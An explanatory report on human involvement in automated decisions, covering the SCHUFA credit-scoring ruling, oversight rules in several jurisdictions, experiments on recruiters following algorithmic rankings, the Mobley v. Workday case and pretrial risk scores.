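The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The Court reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that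 relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The Court first held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. To assess the effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. It therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

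The Court asked whether the score was automated, not whether a bank employee had really reviewed the application. It treated the bank's conduct as evidence of how much the score mattered. In *Crediting Humans*, an interview study of German consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) read the judgment as covering any process in which a person merely accepts a system's recommendation. The ruling is narrower, since it concerns a credit bureau that passes a score to another company.

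The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, because it had decided nothing, and the bank would be unable to explain it. Firms could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

### What the ruling requires of bureau and bank

A bureau whose score counts as a decision needs one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court saw only one national law that might authorise SCHUFA's scoring, a section of the German data protection act. It doubted that this section was enough, because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU warned that if the section is not a valid authorisation, SCHUFA acts without a legal basis. German legislators have been working on a replacement, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a legal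 overview written two years after the judgment.

The bureau must also give people meaningful information about the logic involved. In a later case, which Züger and colleagues cite, the Court explained that a person must be able to understand which of their data the firm used and how. The firm does not necessarily have to publish the algorithm to do this.

The bank still has duties after the ruling. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the duties fall on the bureau "rather than just on the lender", and a bank that refuses applicants automatically is also making an automated decision. PayTechLaw warns banks against using the score as a knock-out criterion unless they are ready to meet Article 22, with clear information for applicants and a way to complain. A bank that wants to stay outside the article should be able to show that it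 weighed the whole application and that the score played only a supporting role. It may help to document a person's involvement, though a signed form alone would not show that the person had weighed the application.

Other industries have the same division of labour. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that AI systems often do preparatory work, much as credit bureaus do, according to DataGuidance's legal news item *Hamburg*.

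### Proving that a bank relied on the score

Under the judgment, the same score can be a decision at one bank and only information at another. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the judgment but points out that a bureau has to inform people before it processes their data, when it cannot know how each client will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers may use it too. Genicot suggests treating every bureau score as a decision. American law already requires bureaus to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used.

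Even afterwards, it is hard to tell how much a bank relied on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with poor scores, but would have refused 80 of those 95 anyway because they also have a recent default or too little income. The score changed the outcome for only 15 people, although the 95% refusal rate suggests near-total reliance. The rate also does not show which applicants those 15 were.

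German courts disagree about who should bear this uncertainty. Several courts of first instance placed it on SCHUFA. According to PayTechLaw, the Leipzig regional court held in 2024 that an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough. The Bamberg regional court inferred such influence from the commercial use of the score and from bank letters, and awarded 1,000 euros. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court presumed that a lender that pays for the score relies on it, unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. SCHUFA could not, and the court awarded 3,000 euros for several violations. SCHUFA said it would appeal all three rulings.

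The higher regional courts have mostly put the burden of proof on the applicant. The Nuremberg court (OLG Nürnberg) explained why in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), a notice that it intended to dismiss an appeal. The credit bureau had told three banks that the probability of the claimant paying was below 4%. But of the two refusals he relied on, the bureau had sent the first lender only entries from public registers, and it denied sending the second a score. The second lender had also learned of two payment defaults and an entry in the register of debtors, which would normally be reason enough to refuse credit. The judges held that a claimant must prove that the score was decisive. They did not require the bureau to supply the missing facts, because it knows no more than he does about how a bank decides.

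In January 2026 the higher regional court in Bamberg (OLG Bamberg) took the same line in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). The claimant had only a vague suspicion that his score had kept him from renting a flat, and a private landlord might have had a higher offer.

In June, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), applied a similar rule to a request for information. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating in 2019, and its system could automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice after a bad result. A lower court had ruled that this was enough to require the credit bureau to explain the rating. The higher court set that judgment aside because nobody had established that the company made any particular decision about him.

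These rulings are sound on their facts, and the Nuremberg claimant had a weak case. Together, though, they reopen much of the gap that the CJEU tried to close. A person has to show that an automated decision took place before getting the information that would explain it, and the evidence is in the files of a company that is usually not a party to the case. PayTechLaw notes that claimants had sued only SCHUFA up to the time of its overview.

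A bank can measure its reliance on the score by comparing applicants just above its cut-off with those just below. If it approves 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, and they hardly differ in income or payment history, the score accounts for most of the drop. This method works less well far below the cut-off, where applicants have other problems. A single applicant cannot make the comparison, but a regulator could ask a bank for the figures. The presumption in Bayreuth also gives SCHUFA a reason to find out how its customers use the score, perhaps by requiring them to report it.

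### How German banks place people in credit decisions

Züger and colleagues held a round table with 13 participants from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups, then interviewed 19 experts in 13 sessions. Ten of the experts worked for lenders, and the others included people from SCHUFA and the German financial regulator. The study covers consumer loans of up to about a million euros.

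In the process they describe, the bank's system combines its own data on an applicant with an outside credit score, usually SCHUFA's, and gives a traffic-light rating. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. If the rating is yellow, the adviser passes the case to a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system. Staff can also depart from a recommendation or bypass the system in special circumstances.

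The interviewees insisted that people make the decisions, and some of their examples are persuasive. One man had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. Parents on parental leave had a similar problem, so an employee handled their home loan manually. Züger and colleagues call this role "special case handling" and propose adding it to the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues distinguish.

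Human discretion also worked against some applicants, who would not have been better off with more human involvement. An adviser recalled colleagues in the credit department turning down a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. A researcher described lenders refusing applications that looked good on paper because an employee had a bad feeling about them.

All this is hard to reconcile with the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score almost always leads to refusal. Part of the explanation may be that discretion is concentrated on uncertain cases, which get a yellow light. Analysts have time and freedom to judge these, while advisers are told to reject applicants with a red light. The people the system treats worst may therefore get the least independent review. The study cannot settle this because it relies on expert interviews and reports no override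 rates. Bank employees also have an interest in describing their own judgement as important.

The traffic light also makes reliance on the score harder to detect. An adviser may never look at the SCHUFA score and may sincerely deny relying on it, even though it helped determine the colour on the screen.

Some staff misunderstood the tool and called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules set by the bank. Even experts sometimes greatly overestimated its abilities. Someone who thinks that a system has learned from millions of loans may hesitate to contradict it, and may not realise that it has no rule for parental leave. Züger and colleagues also list bonuses and how a bank treats mistakes among the things that influence reviewers. An employee who faces serious consequences for one bad loan is safer following a red light, regardless of the effect on the applicant.

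### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm can try to escape it by adding a person. In joint guidelines of 2018, which the European Data Protection Board endorsed, European data protection authorities warned that a firm cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Lawmakers have since written their own definitions of human involvement into other laws. The table compares these definitions on five points.

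| | EU guidelines on Article 22 | UK law and regulator's guidance | California's privacy rules | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Competence to change the decision | Competence to weigh up and interpret the recommendation | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Understands the system's capacities and limits, can interpret its output, is aware of automation bias |
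| Information | Considers all relevant data | Considers all available input data and additional factors | Analyses the output and any other relevant information | No list of what to read in each case |
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can go against the recommendation | Can make or change the decision | Can disregard, override or reverse the output |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum, but the deployer must give "necessary support" |
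| Timing | As part of the decision | In the taking of the decision | When making or changing the decision | While the system is in use |

#### The EU: Article 22 and the Digital Omnibus

The guidelines call for oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. OLG Nürnberg accepts most of this. It requires a reviewer who is answerable for the substance of the decision, has the information and skills to make it, and does more than adopt the recommendation. But the court lets the reviewer check only for results that seem implausible. This is a much lighter task, and it would catch the case of the man with no income and a large severance payment only if the reviewer noticed that his file looked odd.

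In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would state when automated decisions are allowed and let a firm use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves the article away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions".

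The member states seem to have had doubts too. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, revises the proposal. It appears to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records that an advisory committee gave its opinion in March. The current Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply unless Parliament and Council agree on a new text.

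The Commission's version has some merit. Züger and colleagues observe that the prohibition has led firms to include people pro forma. A bank that may automate openly would have less reason to employ someone just to click "confirm", though it would also have less reason to employ someone who reads the file.

#### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. The Act generally permits such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Ministers can specify by regulation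 what counts as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, described meaningful review in guidance on AI that predates the Act. It said reviewers should weigh up the recommendation, consider all the input data and take other factors into account. Their decisions may count as solely automated if they routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Because both conditions must be met, routine agreement alone does not make their decisions solely automated.

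#### California

California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If nobody meets this test, the business must give notice, explain its use of the technology on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out.

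An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision, which is close to the test of whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. The regulator dropped this provision, so the rules do not cover a decision by a careful reviewer, even one who gives an algorithm's score decisive weight. Many bank loans are outside the rules anyway, because the underlying privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

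#### The EU AI Act

Under the other three sets of rules, human involvement mostly determines whether a decision counts as automated. The AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems regardless, and its high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias (the article's own term). Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

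The provider has probably failed if a lender's screen shows a red light and hides the reasons. If the screen is good but the lender punishes staff for overrides, the lender has failed. A bank that builds its own system has both sets of duties. Knowing about automation bias does not give a reviewer the time or evidence to resist it. The legal scholar Ben Green has criticised oversight mandates in general for relying on abilities that people often lack. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies how to meet the requirement or who the person should be.

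Lenders have some time to work it out, because a separate part of the Omnibus, now law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, some banks may not be affected, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which is how the managers in the German study described their traffic lights. Article 22 has no such exclusion, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

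#### Before or after the decision

A person who hears complaints about automated refusals is not involved in the refusals themselves. European and British law require firms that decide automatically to provide such a person as a safeguard, and in California an appeal to someone who can overturn the result can replace the right to opt out. A review after the decision may help an applicant more than a hurried check before it, because the applicant can explain what the system missed. But it helps only those who complain, and the American insurance figures suggest that most people may not.

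### Four minutes per file

Jana, an invented loan officer, has 440 working minutes a day for 110 applications, or four minutes each. The system marks 70 green, 30 red and 10 yellow, and she forwards the yellow ones to a risk analyst. Reading a file properly, with payslips and bank statements, takes 12 minutes, and she does this for 10 of the 30 red applications. For the other 20, she looks only at the colour and clicks "refuse", and the letter goes out. She can approve a red application for up to 10,000 euros if she writes down her reasons, but above that amount she has to follow the system's colour rating.

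Jana knows what the colours mean, which may satisfy California's requirement that she can interpret the output. She believes the system learns from past loans, but it applies fixed rules, so she hardly understands its limits as the AI Act envisages. Under the Act, the bank would be responsible for her misunderstanding if the provider's instructions were clear.

She meets the European, British and Californian standards on information in the 10 cases she reads. She doesn't meet them in the other 20, because she has access to the payslips but doesn't consider them. Under the lighter test from Nuremberg she might pass in all 30, provided she really scans them for implausible results. She has adequate authority up to 10,000 euros but none above it, so the bank's refusals above that amount are automated unless somebody else reviews them. The timing of her review is adequate, since no refusal takes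 effect before she acts.

None of these laws would directly address her four minutes per file, yet that limit explains why she leaves 20 files unread. The bank could fix this without hiring anyone. Reading all 30 red files would take 360 minutes and leave 80 minutes for the other 80 applications. One minute each may be enough to confirm a green light or forward a yellow one. The bank would also have to stop measuring her by average time per file and allow extra minutes for overrides, so that she doesn't lose time whenever she helps an applicant.

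In this example, the bank or the system's provider has all the duties and Jana has none, though an applicant who calls to complain will ask for her because she signed the letter.

Better review at the bank might not stop the bureau from making automated decisions. Suppose Jana now reads all 30 red files carefully and refuses 28 of them, mostly because she trusts the SCHUFA score. By any of these definitions, a person has made the bank's decisions. But she has also drawn strongly on the score, so under the CJEU's ruling SCHUFA may have made 28 automated decisions that day. SCHUFA has no way of knowing whether it did.

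## Recruiters who follow an algorithm's ranking

A large employer may get hundreds of applications for one vacancy, but a recruiter has time to read only a few dozen, so software scores each CV against the job description and ranks the applicants. The recruiter then decides whom to contact or interview. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure from the careers website Resume Builder that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

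A recruiter who works from a ranked list may review only the top of it. Suppose 400 people apply, and she reads the first 40 CVs and invites eight people. The other 360 applicants get the same refusal letter as the 32 she turned down, but the ranking alone decided their cases, even if the software has no "reject" function. If a strong applicant was ranked 210th, rejecting them is an error of omission, and the recruiter will never learn of it. Most experiments on hiring test only how people treat the applicants they do see.

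### Better software and less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether recruiters try less hard when their software is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform, at their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested real people's numeracy, so he knew the right answer in every case.

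Dell'Acqua assigned the recruiters at random to four groups and told those with software how accurate it was. For the first 12 applications, they learned after each decision whether they had been right. The results below come from the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The accuracy and time figures for the groups with software are the average for the group without software plus the effect he estimated.

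| Software | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | – | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Right over 99% of the time | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better of the two imperfect programs made recruiters less attentive and less accurate. The evidence on attention is fairly good, since recruiters with the 75% program spent about 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% program. However, the 85% group took about as long as recruiters with no software, so the difference seems to come more from the 75% program making people work harder than from the 85% program making them work less hard. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because the one-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The gap is larger on a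 ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence, but there it is only borderline statistically significant.

In Dell'Acqua's tables, every group with software did better on average than the group without it, although the gain from the 85% program was too small to distinguish from zero. Across the three programs, software raised accuracy by about six percentage points. The popular claim that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none therefore goes further than the data. Collins (2024) quotes it in *Human-AI collaboration* from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*.

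Recruiters using the 85% program would have done better still by accepting all its recommendations. They were wrong in about 26 of every 100 decisions. The program's own mistakes can explain at most 15 of those, so at least 11 came from overriding correct advice. In the last group, recruiters who knew that the program was almost never wrong still departed from it about 15% of the time, and nearly every departure was an error. These recruiters were paying attention, and their main problem was algorithm aversion. Human review made the 85% program's results about 11 points worse and left the 75% program's results roughly unchanged.

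Recruiters who described themselves as experienced gained about 11 points from the near-perfect program, while the others gained 17. With the 75% program, the experienced recruiters gained three points and the others almost nothing. A habit of relying on one's own judgement helps when the software is poor but reduces the benefit of excellent software, though these subgroups are small.

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a simple model. Checking an application takes work, so a recruiter does it only when the software is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose she checks whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If a program is 70% reliable on each of 1,000 applications, she checks them all and catches every error. If it is 95% reliable, she checks none and 50 errors get through, so the better program leads to a worse result.

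The model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so extra effort could improve accuracy much less than the model assumes. A firm that bought the weaker software to keep its staff alert would be paying for 30 seconds of work per application to reach 75% accuracy, when the better software could reach 85% without a recruiter. That comparison is fair only for a task like this one, with a single measurable criterion.

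### Biased recommendations

A program can also consistently favour one group. Wilson and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, tested how such a program affects people's choices. Their 528 participants came from a US online panel and were members of the public rather than professional recruiters. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men with equally good work histories, and the fifth was clearly unqualified.

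Participants first chose candidates without recommendations. They then did three rounds, in random order, with a simulated AI system. In one round it recommended both groups equally, in another it was moderately biased, and in the third it recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. For the moderate bias, the researchers either copied or reversed the preferences that three real language models showed when ranking CVs.

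For well-paid jobs, participants without recommendations picked more White than non-White candidates about 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when the recommendations were moderately biased towards White candidates, and to 90% when they were severely biased. With moderate and severe biases towards non-White candidates, it fell to 25% and 9%.

The researchers excluded rounds in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. In the remaining rounds, participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, and 90% of the time the one left out was not White. That gives each White candidate a 95% chance of selection and each non-White candidate a 55% chance, a ratio of 0.58. With the moderate bias, the chances are 87.5% and 62.5%, a ratio of 0.71. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

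Anchoring may well explain much of this. Participants saw the recommendations beside the CVs from the start, so they read each CV already knowing whether the system favoured the candidate. Someone who has to drop one of four equally good candidates needs a reason, and the recommendation supplies one. The candidates' equal quality also limits what the experiment can show, because following the system never meant choosing a weaker candidate. Participants might have resisted a recommendation to pass over a clearly better one.

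They also had little chance of noticing the bias, because two recommended names out of five look unremarkable on one shortlist and the pattern appears only across many shortlists. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor still moved towards the favoured group in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing, as many workplace bias courses require, seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, though none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

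### Oversight by professionals in Italy and Germany

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals for a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each made 12 choices between two applicants, for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task. For the job, the task was to add up numbers for five minutes. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well on the task.

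One third of the participants decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI system that did not use gender or nationality. The rest had a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They did not follow either much, and chose the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

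Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not remove bias by nationality. Small shifts add up when they all go the same way. For example, if reviewers who would otherwise split evenly follow advice 55% of the time, and the advice always favours the man, men will get 550 of 1,000 jobs in which the choice is between a man and a woman.

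The Commission's summaries of the study differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Both statements are accurate. Gaudeul and colleagues call the overseers' resistance to the advice algorithm aversion, but it did not work as a safeguard because it was no stronger against the discriminatory system. The overseers' own preferences affected their choices just as much with AI as without it.

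In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the algorithm. The EU AI Act relies on overseers to limit risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. People who see their job as representing the company are poorly placed to limit those risks unless the company tells them to.

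The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that professionals resist AI advice and the general public does not. The Americans had four minutes to compare full CVs, and their candidates were equally good by design. The Europeans saw a short table of characteristics, had just stated their own preferences about each one, and earned money for a right answer. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were professionals too, and they followed the 85% program about three times out of four.

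### Recruiters at work

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) is one of the few studies of recruiters doing their ordinary jobs. It covers 58,765 vacancies handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 20 people. The software first offers a list of 100 candidates, which the recruiter may use or skip. Names, photos and gender are hidden.

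Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted, so that 1 means parity. If recruiters had contacted only the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who searched without looking at the list reached 0.81, and those who looked at the list and then did their own search reached 0.85.

The improvement came in two steps. The candidates recruiters picked from the software's list had a ratio of 0.79, already more balanced than the software's own selection, and those they later found through their own search had a ratio of 0.88. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for variety, consciously or not. Because gender was hidden, they could have done so only by guessing it from people's careers.

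The study can't establish that the list caused the better balance. Recruiters chose which vacancies to use it for, partly by industry and difficulty, and used it for 63% of them. The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so a different mix of vacancies could change it. But Jobindex's recruiters could look for people the software had not suggested, which no participant in the other experiments could do. A firm can let its recruiters do the same without knowing exactly why the ratio rose.

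The experiments used random assignment, so they can show that a recommendation changes people's choices, but they are much less informative about how large the effect is in an office. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour, and the Americans made four decisions. A working recruiter uses the same software for years, with colleagues to consult and a hiring manager who complains about bad shortlists. She might learn where the software goes wrong, or stop checking its rankings altogether.

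A recruiter at work also gets less feedback than the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment. He told them 12 times whether they had been right, but an employer almost never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Jobindex does not know which of the people it contacts are hired. Recruiters can therefore work with a ranking for a long time without learning how often it is wrong.

### After the algorithm is gone

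An employer that discovers its software is biased can switch it off, but this may not restore its recruiters' old judgement, depending on how the software changed it. A recruiter who had merely stopped reading applications carefully can start again once the recommendations stop. If the recommendations had anchored her judgement, that effect should also mostly fade once she no longer sees them. But a recruiter who used them to learn what a good applicant looks like has learned a rule, and she may keep applying it on her own.

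None of the three hiring experiments can separate these possibilities, because none ended with a round of unaided decisions. Dell'Acqua, like Wilson and colleagues, put the unaided decisions first, and Gaudeul and colleagues compared separate groups. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings and written by the researchers who ran the American experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not deal with this kind of influence, and points to similar findings on medical diagnosis and the perception of emotions.

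In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute directly tested whether people learn a wrong rule from an AI system. In three experiments, people sorted images of tissue according to whether they showed an invented disease. Some had help from an AI system that made the same mistake on every image of a certain kind. Those people tended to make the mistake too, and they kept making it when they sorted new images without the system. Less effort can't explain the later mistakes, because there was no longer any advice to follow.

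In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot used a series of experiments with 1,401 people to study how such errors can grow. In one experiment, participants judged whether a set of faces looked on average more sad or more happy, and answered "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers said "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who worked with the algorithm then became more biased, even in the answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's answer for a new set of faces. The algorithm influenced participants more than other people did. However, participants who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate.

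Recruitment platforms can create a feedback loop, because recruiters' choices become training data for a model whose rankings shape later choices. Kaya and Bogers suspect that Jobindex's software learned some of its bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos. Jobindex did not retrain the model during their study, so neither the recruiters' more balanced choices nor any new bias of theirs could change it.

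Neither Vicente and Matute nor Glickman and Sharot tested recruiters, and their participants did not have years of experience with the task. An algorithm may change an experienced recruiter's judgement less than that of someone who has just learned about an invented disease. An employer could test this by having its recruiters rank a few dozen old applications without the software, before introducing it and again a year later.

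### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to handle applications, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, in federal court in northern California, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire.

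American laws against job discrimination apply to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, but she let the case continue on the theory that it might be an agent. If an employer delegates a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants, whoever performs it becomes the employer's agent for that purpose. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which goes beyond mechanically applying the employers' criteria. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants would not be an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding who goes forward.

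Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. The remaining claims rest on disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without a legal justification. Mobley does not have to prove intent for these claims.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action. People aged 40 and over could join if they had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and its software had not recommended them. Workday told the court that its customers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants screened with HiredScore, a program Workday had acquired. The test at this stage is lenient, and Workday can later ask the court to break up the collective. The court did not find in any of these rulings that the software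 discriminated.

The agent theory adds a defendant, but the employer remains liable for its own hiring regardless of who made the software. The theory also makes the recruiters' behaviour important evidence. It is harder to argue that Workday's customers handed over the job of rejecting people if their recruiters read the low-ranked applications and made up their own minds, and much easier if the recruiters opened only the top of the list. Workday therefore has an interest in showing that its customers' recruiters exercised their own judgement, although it neither employs them nor sets their workload.

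The recruiter faces the least legal risk, because federal judges generally do not hold individual employees personally liable under these laws, though her employer can still discipline her for a bad shortlist. She is also the least able to detect a biased ranking, since she sees one vacancy at a time. Her employer can compare selection rates across its own vacancies, and the vendor may be able to compare them across thousands of customers if they report whom they interviewed and hired. A contract clause requiring both firms to exchange these figures would do more to uncover bias than one stating that the customer makes the final decision.

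## Bail judges who depart from a risk score

In the hiring experiments, people often followed a biased ranking. American judges also see an algorithm's recommendation when they decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, but many routinely override it. Their decisions are the strongest field evidence that people don't simply defer to algorithms. The evidence that these overrides improve decisions is much weaker.

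### What the score predicts and how it reaches the judge

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. The judge does not decide guilt or punishment at this stage. The main concern is whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a pretrial risk score estimates how likely that is.

A well-known tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine factors covering age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on six levels each, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then turns these results into a recommendation. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, most such tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The tools are moderately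 accurate. In one study the review cites, six pretrial tools would score a defendant who later misbehaves higher than one who does not roughly 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes how bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city receive risk scores. The judge gets a report with the scores, the recommendation and the factors behind them. The report also contains facts that the algorithm ignores, such as the details of the charges, whether the defendant is homeless, and an officer's note that he may be a danger to a witness. The algorithm recommends detention when the defendant has the highest score for new crime, which is about 16% of cases. The judge can override the recommendation for any reason. She usually decides from the report before the hearing, where the defendant appears by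 video link, generally for less than five minutes.

### Whether a score changes decisions

A risk score can change judges' decisions without improving them, and a judge who rejects the score may be wrong. Researchers can study whether decisions changed more easily than whether they improved, because courts record every decision.

Kentucky made pretrial risk assessments mandatory in 2011. A study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported by The Intercept (2020), found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. The rise was larger for defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways."

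Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013 and separated the effects of recommendations and risk predictions. Judges received the same kind of prediction throughout, but only some cases came with a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article about the study, that judges changed their decisions even though the predictions had not changed. Better information about the defendant therefore can't explain the effect. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point out that she followed it.

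The effect of a risk tool also faded in Virginia, which introduced one for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In a brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argued that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac's later study of Virginia found that the tool's influence on sentences declined over time. If judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves, one would expect that influence to have grown.

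Neither state randomly chose which judges or cases would get the tool, so other changes in the courts could have affected the results. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial. For a random half of first hearings, they gave the judge the PSA's scores and recommendation. For the other half, they calculated the recommendation but did not show it. The judge chose between cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to be released, and a signature bond, where he only promises to return. The table uses counts for the trial's first 1,891 cases from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

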